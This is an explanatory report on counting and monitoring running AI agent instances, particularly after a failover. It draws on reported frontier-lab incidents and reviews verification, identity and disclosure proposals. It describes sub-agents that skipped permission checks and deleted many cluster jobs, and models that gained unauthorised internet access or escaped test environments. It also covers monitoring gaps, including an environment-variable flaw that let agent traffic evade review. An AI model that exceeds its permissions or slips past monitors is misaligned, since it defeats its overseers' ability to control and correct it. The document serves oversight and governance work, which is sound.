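Anthropic knew the models were running, kept the transcripts and could presumably have shut the service down, so the models were not unsupervised instances. But it lacked a safeguard, as well as the signal that would have revealed the safeguard was missing.

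A drop in alerts can reveal a broken filter only if the filter once worked. Suppose the refund company's filter for forged receipts flags one claim in 1,000, and the agent handles four claims a minute, or 5,760 a day. The filter should produce five or six flags a day. The chance of a day with none is 0.999^5,760 ≈ 0.3%, so a supervisor who tracked the number would soon suspect a fault. The classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms had been off from the beginning, so there was no drop to notice.

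Testing can reveal a filter that has never worked. After a failover, the refund company could submit a forged receipt, then check that the filter blocks the claim and that the alert reaches its staff. Checking the alert matters because a setting like Anthropic's disables both the blocking and the alert.

### The retrospective review

Because Anthropic still had the transcripts, it could look for misuse afterwards. Its model Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message people sent during the eleven months and marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but identified a handful of conversations that might have had both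 harmless and harmful uses.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. In the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. The review is good evidence against obvious misuse, but staff read only transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 had flagged, so the strength of that evidence depends on how much the model missed. The short conversations are also less reassuring than they sound, because the average contractor had 2,660 exchanges (133 million ÷ 50,000), and Anthropic itself argues, in explaining why it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days, that some misuse is visible only across many requests.

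Anthropic said the discovery implied an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Its February risk report had not considered the human feedback platforms as a source of risk. The company has since raised its February rating for the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

Other faults in the August report support that warning. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a passage about misconfigured filters that failed to keep certain transcripts out of the training data for several generations of models before anyone noticed. Anthropic also found more routes by which its models' private reasoning leaked into their training scores, after believing it had removed almost all of them.

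In April 2026, an outside tip alerted Anthropic to another failure on the contractor platforms. A few contractors had obtained an API key, a credential that lets software use Anthropic's models, and had used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that this access had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. The stop control worked, containing the access within 90 minutes of Anthropic learning about it, but the access had gone unnoticed for several weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

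### Agents that nobody was logging

In a separate incident, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring did not cover this employee's use of AI. The agent started sub-agents to help with the task. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the sub-agents ran without the usual permission checks, and the monitoring did not cover them either.

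One sub-agent then deleted many of the jobs on the cluster, which is how Anthropic discovered the agents. The company thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only the jobs it had started, but it can't be sure because it has no monitoring record and had to guess the agent's purpose from the deletions. After the classifier gap, by contrast, Anthropic could read what the contractors had typed.

These agents were unsupervised instances because they failed the monitoring test. They seem to have passed the stop test, since, according to thezvi, Anthropic shut the agent down after finding it. It is unclear whether any inventory listed them. No public account of a frontier AI company comes closer to the problem a failover could cause, although here an agent started the extra copies during normal work.

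The old instructions resemble Knight Capital's old code, which went unused for years until the firm reused the flag that had once switched it on. Recovery scripts are especially likely to contain such instructions because engineers write them in advance and may not run them again until a disaster.

Counting incidents like this one would not give a good estimate of how many agents run without logs. If the sub-agent had deleted only its own jobs, it would probably have finished the task and nobody would have heard of it. A stray copy of the refund agent would be just as hard to notice if it paid only valid claims that no other copy had handled.

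Anthropic's risk assessment lists a lasting rogue deployment inside the company's own systems among eight ways that a misaligned model could cause catastrophic harm. The company expects to detect one, partly because a model would have to reason about such a plan many times and the monitors would probably catch that reasoning at least once. thezvi doubts this because Anthropic failed to notice its models' unintended internet access during tests until events at OpenAI prompted a search.

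The unlogged agents partly support the doubt, since repeated reasoning helps only if a monitor reads some of it. But they don't refute Anthropic's argument, which is about a deployment that persists and aims at catastrophe. The agents ran for one employee's task and do not appear to have tried to stay hidden. Anthropic's threat model also excludes honest mistakes, so it doesn't cover an accidental copy of an agent, even one that does serious damage.

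### A search that missed a fourth incident

Even a company that keeps good records can search the wrong ones. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

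Anthropic found these incidents by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January.

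It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic kept the first search narrow so it could disclose the incidents quickly, and relied on an AI agent to identify which transcripts to include. The second search did not require knowing in advance which tests had internet access, so it could correct a wrong belief about that. An operator looking for stray agents after a failover has the same choice. It can quickly check the sites where it believes agents were running, or search everything for signs of an agent's activity, such as requests that use the agent's keys. The refund company could reasonably do the quick check on the first day,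 but it should not close the incident based on that check alone.

### Anthropic's later controls

Anthropic reported that it now has blocking controls that would very likely have prevented the sub-agents from skipping permission checks. As of the August risk report, its after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover every employee or all activity on the most sensitive clusters.

On August 31 Anthropic described further changes, most of them in response to the incidents in the cybersecurity tests. The company said it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. If that configuration was wrong, little else prevented the model from reaching the internet. Anthropic has since added a real-time classifier. When a model tries to break out of a test or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts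 a person.

The classifier can therefore prevent harm that a later review could only detect. It must also work after a failover, so an operator who copied the design would have to install it at the standby site and decide whether an agent may continue when the classifier does not respond.

Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced safeguards to verify before every evaluation that the test environment is isolated. A single check when the environment is built would miss any later change to its network. Similarly, a rehearsal that finds a standby site's firewall rules correct would miss any change made afterwards.

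The wider after-the-fact monitoring and the unfinished controls against accidentally running agents with weaker protections are both directly relevant to the unlogged agents. Anthropic is placing the controls on its internal inference systems, which run the models. This is a good location because every agent has to send requests to a model, no matter which employee or script started it. But if the servers running the models move to another site, the controls have to move with them.

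In early April, before the July incidents, Anthropic started a company-wide security effort that at one point occupied about 150 product engineers. The effort included tighter access to model weights. Anthropic also retired old infrastructure configurations and increased what it can observe on the machines themselves. This could reveal an agent that sends no logs of its own, because the agent still uses the processor and the network.

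Anthropic's longer-term goal is an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep central logs of all critical AI development activity and use AI to search them for problems, including harmful behaviour by staff or models. It plans to reach this state by the time AI can double the pace of AI progress. Until then, it has to decide which activity to examine first.

### What the coverage figures count

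Anthropic uses AI models to review records of its internal agents' activity after the fact. This monitoring covers some kinds of activity in full, samples others, and omits the rest. Anthropic logs most of the omitted activity, so staff can investigate it later if they learn of a problem some other way.

In March 2026, OpenAI said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic fell outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief UK. This traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap. In standard deployments, its monitor covers the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and tool use.

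| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | Text processed by agent software | Internal coding traffic |
| Share covered | Roughly half reaches the monitor that reads both an agent's inputs and its outputs | More than 99.9% |
| Known to be outside | Some employees and some activity on sensitive clusters | Mainly bespoke or local setups |
| What people examine | About 50 cases a week | Exchanges that the monitor finds problematic |

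OpenAI's coverage looks about twice as good as Anthropic's, but the two figures have different denominators. Anthropic has also widened its coverage since July and has a second monitor that reads only the agents' outputs. Still, the comparison suggests that monitoring nearly all of one company's routine coding work is practical.

Sampling is better at catching repeated mistakes than single ones. If a monitor reads a random one in 100 refund decisions and an agent makes the same mistake in 200 of them, the monitor has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of reading at least one of those mistakes. If the agent makes only one disastrous decision, the chance is 1%, and by the time the monitor reads it, the money has gone. Both figures assume that every decision is logged. If a stray copy sends no logs, the monitor cannot read any of its decisions, whatever the sampling rate.

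High coverage of traffic can also hide low coverage of agents. For example, a company might have 1,000 agents, of which 990 run on its standard system and each make 10,000 requests a day. The other ten run on machines that engineers set up by hand and each make 500.

- Requests outside monitoring: 10 × 500 = 5,000, out of 9,905,000, or about 0.05%.
- Agents outside monitoring: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.

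The company could truthfully report that it monitored more than 99.9% of its traffic while one agent in 100 had no monitoring. OpenAI has not published a figure for agents, so its ratio may be better or worse. An agent that engineers restore by hand during disaster recovery, on whatever machines are available, is itself a bespoke setup, so an emergency could leave previously monitored agents unmonitored.

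The figure also covers only coding. Companies use agents for other work, and they run models in training and in tests. In July 2026, four months after publishing its figure, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sealed test environment. That does not contradict the figure, because a test may not count as internal coding traffic. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators working inside a company check the broader claim that monitors cover every internal use of its models.

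Even complete coverage does not guarantee that anyone notices a problem. Anthropic's monitors produce so many false alarms that a second program filters them before staff see any. thezvi reports that the filter removes all but about one in 185 false alarms, but that in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine ones. If nearly all of the 50 alarms staff read each week are false, they would have to read about 50 × 185 = 9,250 a week without the filter. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but probably not enough to do without a filter.

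Outsiders have so far been able to check little of this. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them and considered none as severe as those it already knew about. METR also reviewed the August report's chapter on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Such a review can't establish whether Anthropic had failed to count any running agents, although it can test the company's reasoning.

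The public version of the report is also incomplete. Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and had it review a draft. According to The Next Web, the review included an objection that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

A company can calculate coverage only from the activity it knows about, which is the hardest problem with any coverage figure. If Anthropic had calculated its classifier coverage in February from the systems it then considered risky, it would have left out the human feedback platforms, and the missing 133 million exchanges would not have lowered the result. OpenAI's figure is somewhat more reassuring because the company has identified some traffic that it does not monitor, so it evidently has a way to find activity outside its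 monitoring. OpenAI could still miss an instance running on separate hardware with its own copy of the weights.

The refund company could avoid part of this problem by taking its total from the payment service's records instead of its own logs. During the 40-minute network break, the agent in Ireland paid 160 customers without sending any logs, while the copy in Frankfurt paid 140 and logged every payment. The company's logs would show only the 140 monitored payments, so coverage would appear to be 100%. The payment service's records would show all 300 payments, so the true coverage was 47%.

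## Proposals for counting running instances

The refund company could discover its 160 unlogged payments only by checking its logs against records kept elsewhere, and it can look for unlogged agents the same way. Instance accounting means regularly comparing the instances an operator has authorised, the instances that are running and the instances its monitors receive data from. Several published proposals would supply part of this comparison, but most have other purposes, such as investigating scams or enforcing treaties on AI training. Any assessment of how well they would work after a failover is therefore inference.

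### Comparing three lists

Suppose a company has authorised 1,000 instances. Its servers are running 1,012, and its monitors receive data from 996 of those. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that 12 extra instances were running. Matching the lists entry by entry shows that only 994 of the authorised instances are running, so the problem is larger:

- Running without authorisation: 1,012 − 994 = 18.
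- Authorised but not running: 1,000 − 994 = 6.
- Running without monitoring: 1,012 − 996 = 16.

The totals differ by only 12 because the six missing instances offset six of the 18 extra ones. If 18 authorised instances had stopped, both totals would have been 1,000 and nobody would have noticed a problem. The company also needs to know which instances are on each list. None, some or all of the 16 unmonitored instances could be among the 18 unauthorised ones, so between 18 and 34 instances have at least one of the two problems.

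After a failover, the pattern for each instance suggests what happened to it.

| Authorised | Running | Monitored | Likely explanation | What the operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A standby started without its log collector | Hold its payments until logs arrive |
| No | Yes | Yes | Nobody registered the replacement, or the original came back | Decide which copy should work and stop the other |
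| No | Yes | No | Someone restored a copy by hand, or forgot a standby | Save its memory, then stop it |
| Yes | Not on the list | No | The original is in the failed region | Keep the entry open until someone checks |

In the last row, the original may be unreachable rather than stopped. If six agents failed over from Ireland to Frankfurt and nobody updated the registry, the replacements would account for six of the 18 unauthorised instances. The company would still have to explain the other 12 and find out whether the originals in Ireland were still working.

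The comparison does not test the stop controls. To test them, the operator has to send a harmless command, such as a one-minute pause, and check that each instance carries it out.

Comparing lists made at different times produces false alarms. If 1,000 instances each run for eight hours on average, about 125 start every hour. If the registry list is five minutes older than the list of running instances, about ten new instances will look unauthorised. The operator can repeat the comparison ten minutes later and investigate only the instances that are still unexplained. However, a stray copy that runs for less than ten minutes could then go undetected, and the refund agent can pay 40 customers in that time.

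The operator also has to decide what to count as one instance. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an AI agent that makes 17 copies of itself to improve a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or 18. They separate two legal problems: "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identification, which tells AI agents apart by their lasting goals. An operator cleaning up after a failover can avoid the harder question about goals by counting every copy that could keep working after the others had stopped, which gives 18 in this example.

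### Checking the count against computing use

The list of running instances usually comes from a scheduler or a cloud account, so it omits any copy that neither of them tracks. But a copy that runs its own model needs accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the calculations for AI. To look for unlisted copies, the operator can compare the hours its accelerators worked with the hours accounted for in its records.

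Suppose a cluster of 500 accelerators used 11,192 accelerator-hours yesterday. The logs of authorised instances account for 10,300 of those hours, and known overhead, such as loading models and testing hardware, accounts for another 700. That leaves 192 hours, which is what a copy running on eight accelerators would use in a day (8 × 24). This estimate is typically off by about 60 hours (its standard error).

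- A leftover of 192 hours is 192 ÷ 60 = 3.2 standard errors. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, chance alone would produce a leftover that large on about one day in 1,500.
- A leftover of 64 hours is only 1.07 standard errors. Chance would produce it on about one day in seven.

The operator has to choose how large a leftover should raise an alarm.

| Alarm level | False alarms | Daily chance of catching a copy that uses 192 hours | Daily chance of catching a copy that uses 64 hours |
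|---|---|---|---|
| 120 hours | About 1 day in 44 | 88% | 18% |
| 180 hours | About 1 day in 741 | 58% | 3% |

A small copy becomes easier to detect the longer it runs. At 64 hours a day, it uses 9 × 64 = 576 hours in nine days, while independent daily errors with a standard error of 60 hours add up to a standard error of 60 × √9 = 180 hours. The unexplained usage is again 3.2 standard errors. But if the operator underestimates its overhead by 64 hours every day, the result looks the same as a stray copy, and waiting longer does not help tell them apart.

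Adding up the hours from several clusters hides stray copies. For ten clusters of this size, the standard error of the total is 60 × √10 ≈ 190 hours, so a copy that uses 192 hours is hard to distinguish from normal error. Checking each cluster separately avoids this problem, but with a 120-hour alarm threshold, ten checks would raise at least one false alarm on about one day in five.

The check also misses an agent that sends its requests to the company's shared model servers, because those servers log the requests and the accelerator hours are therefore accounted for. To find that agent, the company has to check whether the identity that made each request belongs to an authorised instance. An idle standby would also go unnoticed unless the company counts all the hours an accelerator is reserved, not only the hours it is in use.

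*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar method called "compute accounting". A data centre operator would show that too few unverified chip-hours remained for it to have broken an agreement, for instance by secretly training a large model. That standard is much too loose for finding stray agents, because a remainder too small for a large training run could still be enough to run many of them. The paper also suggests limiting the connections between groups of chips, which would prevent large training runs without requiring the operator to account for every chip-hour, but would not affect a copy small enough to run within one group.

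### Measuring the chips from outside

An outside inspector may not trust the operator's logs. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether the current drawn by a GPU, a common type of accelerator, matched the work its operator declared. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and fitted a statistical model to two permitted activities, idling and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even when the operator tried to disguise it. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

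Kimpson's method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on 1,000 GPUs would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day (1,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8), although a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate. The bigger limitation for failover is that a stray agent does inference, which the method treats as permitted. At a standby site where every GPU is supposed to be idle, a model fitted only to idle current might detect an agent, but Kimpson did not test this.

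Measuring a whole building's power has the same limitation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm of a training run, which an agent answering requests doesn't have. In simulations, they detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate.

### Identifiers for instances

Identifiers would let outside services help count instances. Chan and colleagues propose that the company running an AI system attach an ID to each instance and send it with every request to another service. The ID would contain a unique string and either include or link to other information, such as the instance's past incidents and the instances that created it. If the refund agents in Ireland and Frankfurt had separate IDs, the payment service could distinguish their payments even if both used the same key. It could also use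 the ID to report a malfunctioning agent to the company.

Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved instance keep its original ID when a user reloads it, because its earlier incidents and context still matter. Under this rule, if the company restored the refund agent in Frankfurt during a failover while the original was still working in Ireland, the two running instances would share an ID and be counted as one. Their rule for a conversation that splits into two branches fits better, because each branch gets a new ID linked to its ancestor. They also allow a new, linked ID for a reloaded instance, and a company could make that its standard practice for every recovery.

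Chan and colleagues warn that an attacker might use a genuine ID for a different instance. A failover can cause the same confusion without an attacker if the restored copy's saved settings include the old ID.

A model fingerprint is not enough to count running instances. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls it a partial identifier because it groups agents from the same release but cannot tell them apart. It could still reveal an agent running an old model, much as a version check could have revealed the fault on Knight Capital's eighth server.

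Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung argue in *AI Identity* (2026) that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without tying it to particular hardware, because anyone with the weights can run many copies. *MAGIQ* (2026) describes a registration scheme that partly ties agents to hardware. The user registers each agent with a device name, a network address and a port, and a provider signs the entry.

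In the refund example, the agent in Ireland would still match its registration while the company could not reach it, but the authorised replacement in Frankfurt would not. A payment service that checked registrations would then accept requests from the Ireland copy and reject requests from the Frankfurt copy. The failover procedure would therefore have to replace the entry before the Frankfurt copy started work. Registering both sites in advance would avoid the delay, but the payment service would then accept requests from both copies.

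Some companies already give running programs short-lived identities. Under SPIFFE, a standard for such identities, an authority checks a program's properties before issuing it a credential. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE the most mature option for proving which program is making a request, and it can distinguish thousands of copies of one agent. After a failover, the authority's records would list running instances independently of the company's registry. But a stray copy may pass the authority's checks because it is the same program. To catch it, the authority would also have to check how many copies the company had authorised.

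Most organisations are far from this. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat AI agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. They reviewed current standards and found none that covers an agent's identity from creation to retirement. An official US concept paper on the subject gave no guidance on implementation, and a draft from the IETF, an internet standards body, still had unwritten security sections.

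Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry of "A-corps", a new kind of legal entity that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. An A-corp's actions would each need a digital certificate to be legally valid. If the two refund agents belonged to one A-corp and both had its certificate, every duplicate payment would be traceable to the same owner. Customers and courts would know whom to hold responsible without knowing how many agents were involved, but the owner would still have to find and stop the extra one.

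### Privacy and missing identifiers

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that IDs create privacy risks. The times and details of an agent's actions could reveal who was using it, and outsiders could follow one ID across many services, as advertisers follow people with cookies. Hackers or governments might obtain the company's list of which users have which IDs.

To count instances after a failover, the company needs only an identifier, a location, a version and the name of the responsible employee for each instance, not conversations or customer names. It could also give each outside service a different identifier for the same agent and keep the list that links those identifiers to itself. Outsiders could then no longer follow the agent from one service to another, but the company would have to help with any investigation that involved several services.

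An ID requirement could also interrupt a recovery. If the payment service refused every agent without an ID, a fault in the ID system would stop all refunds. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials in which agents without IDs can still use services, and suggest that a payment provider could limit how fast those agents work. If the service allowed an agent without an ID one refund a minute, a stray copy could issue 40 refunds instead of 160 during a 40-minute break, and a legitimate standby could keep working slowly.

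Users who run agents on their own machines are harder to include, because no company assigns IDs to those agents. Without a simple way to get IDs, these users could be shut out of services. This problem matters more to a government trying to count everyone's agents than to an operator counting its own.

### Expiring licences on AI chips

A chip licence would apply the idea of a lease to hardware. The chip would stop or slow down unless it held a valid permission, and its manufacturer, its owner or a regulator would control renewal. However, the licence covers only the chip, and any number of instances, authorised or not, might run on it while the licence lasts.

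If the chips had 30-day licences, the licences would have no effect on the agent in Ireland during a 40-minute network break. They would be more useful after a long disaster, because the chips in a repaired server would need new licences before they could run an old model. But if the owner renewed all the licences automatically to restore capacity, the old model could start again.

The licences would also miss an agent whose program runs on an ordinary server and queries a model elsewhere, because that server has no AI chip to license.

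Shorter licences would stop stray copies sooner but would make every chip depend on the renewal service. Standby sites would be especially vulnerable because, if their chips had been off for months, the licences would have expired and the operator would have to renew hundreds of them at once after a disaster. The operator could avoid this by regularly renewing the licences while the chips were idle, but a forgotten standby site would then also have valid licences.

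Today's chips are a weak basis for more detailed controls. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little trustworthy information about their own use, and that skilled adversaries can modify them or place simulated hardware between the chip and an inspector. Saleh K. proposes measuring how quickly a chip completes set calculations and how its memory behaves, which can indicate whether it is busy. This would help an inspector at a site that should be idle, but it would not show which agent was running.

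### What AI companies could report

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the research institute GovAI, recommends that AI companies publish the fraction of outputs they monitor for each type of deployment and the time between a harmful action and its detection. GovAI knows of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that have published anything about this kind of after-the-fact monitoring.

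Separate figures for each type of deployment could reveal a recovery region with no monitoring, which a company-wide average might hide. The detection time would show how much harm a copy could do before it was found. If detection takes an hour, the refund agent can make 240 wrong payments. Neither figure would include a copy the company had never discovered.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed guide written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. It recommends that companies report how they monitor and log their internal models, and roughly how many employees have each level of access, including access to the weights of capable retired models. Its recommendations do not include reporting how many instances are running. The guide focuses on harmful actions by AI systems or employees, and on each company's highest-risk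 model, so a report that follows it could easily leave out an accidental copy of an older model.

Their schedule could still help after a disaster. A company would update its report within 14 days if an event undermined its argument that a model was safe to use internally. A failover that left a region without monitoring could be such an event, and the update would be a good place to report a count of running instances.

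Another proposal is closer to the computing-use check. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) recommends that companies publish the share of their internal inference that goes to models doing sensitive work, such as AI research. Companies would average this share over a month and could measure it in GPU-hours. The figure could show outsiders that a company was automating its research, but it would not reveal a stray copy. At a company with 10,000 GPUs, a copy that used eight of them for three days would account for 576 of the month's 7.2 million GPU-hours, or 0.008%.

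Companies might object that these figures reveal their research strategy and push competitors to speed up. Charnock and colleagues reply that a company can publish a summary and give the details confidentially to a regulator or auditor. The same arrangement would suit an instance count. A company could publish the number of unexplained instances and tell only an auditor where they are, since their locations might help an attacker.

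### Letting outsiders check the lists

A published count is only as reliable as the lists it is based on. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees. The paper does not discuss instance counts, but these evaluators could request all three lists and match the entries themselves.

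In METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it starts) caused Anthropic's system to misclassify agent traffic, which made the monitors much less likely to review it. METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Engineers often change environment variables when they move a program to another region, so a recovery could trigger a flaw like this by accident. The agent would still be in the inventory and produce logs, and only a comparison with the list of monitored instances would reveal the gap.

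Companies worry that embedded evaluators will learn trade secrets. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest company-owned devices, supervised access and a waiting period before an evaluator may join a competitor, a rule that already applies to some bank examiners. Access can also be too limited. Evaluators would need infrastructure data to make their own list of running instances, but METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could not directly examine the relevant data when they investigated an incident at OpenAI.

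The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Continuous work would be much more useful for counting instances than an annual visit, because a stray copy might last only a few hours.

### Losing the registry

In Daejeon, staff compiled a list from documents and memory because the fire had made their inventory unavailable. A company that lost its registry of AI agents might rebuild it from a list of everything running. In the earlier example, that would enter all 1,012 instances as authorised, so the comparison would no longer reveal the 18 unauthorised ones still running.

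A responsible employee therefore has to confirm each entry. At two minutes each, 1,012 entries would take about 34 hours, or half a day for ten people. Restoring yesterday's copy of the registry would be faster if the agents run for months, but if they last eight hours on average, nearly all of them will have changed since yesterday.

For short-lived agents, the company could authorise a maximum number of copies instead of listing each one. For example, it might allow up to 40 copies of the current refund agent in Ireland. Such a limit stays accurate when agents restart, and staff can rebuild it quickly. But if the company needs only 38 copies, two stray ones can run without exceeding the limit.

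A second registry in another region protects against a fire, but the two registries' records can diverge if the network between them fails. The registry in Ireland might continue to authorise the old refund agent while the one in Frankfurt authorised its replacement. Each region's records would show all of its agents in order. GitHub's rule that only a majority of sites may appoint a new primary would prevent this if it also applied to renewing the old agent's authorisation. A region that could not reach the majority would have to let its agents' authorisations expire, even if the agents were working normally.

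The company could prepare for the loss of every registry by creating a small number of emergency authorisations. Suppose it stores 20 with the payment service for use in Frankfurt, each valid for 24 hours and for refunds up to $100. Staff can then start up to 20 agents while the registries are down, and the payment service rejects the twenty-first. Someone could steal the authorisations, so the payment service should accept them only after two named employees have declared a disaster.

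### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act encourages companies to add redundancy to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 names backup plans as one way to make a system robust. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains that the Act also requires record-keeping under Article 12 and human oversight under Article 14. A standby copy of a hiring agent would therefore need logs and oversight like the original, but the Act does not require the provider to count the copies. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the EU's register records that a system exists and who provides it, so the system's entry would be the same however many copies were running.

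These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act, took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2027 date. An agent that only pays refunds would probably not be high-risk under the Act, so the requirements might never apply to it.

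California, New York and Illinois have laws for developers of frontier models. California's is in force, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026).

| Law | Reports to the state on catastrophic risk | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | Not required |
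| New York, RAISE Act | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Every three months or on another agreed schedule | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | Every year from 2028 |

California, New York and Illinois do not appear to require a count of running instances. Delaney and colleagues quote wording shared by California and New York that requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including models that circumvent oversight. For Illinois, the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, audits and incident reports, but no inventory of instances. The transparency reports describe a model's release date, languages and intended uses, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier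 AI Systems*, and these details are the same for every copy.

Incident reporting would not fill the gap. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A stray copy that the developer has not noticed would not start that period. Even after finding the copy, the developer would probably have nothing to report if it had not hurt or deceived anyone.

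Lawmakers have some reason not to prescribe a counting method. NIST (2026) found that best practices, tested methods and common terms for monitoring deployed AI systems were still at an early stage. A law requiring companies to count instances would first have to define an instance, and companies could report very different numbers depending on whether the definition covered chat sessions, agents or servers.

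A developer could still make a count binding on itself. Delaney and colleagues note that California and New York set no minimum standard for a developer's safety plan but require the developer to follow its own plan. If a developer promised in that plan to compare its three lists every day and after every failover, it would have to do so. Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit of compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor there could reasonably ask to see the comparisons, including any from a day when the developer had moved its agents to another region.
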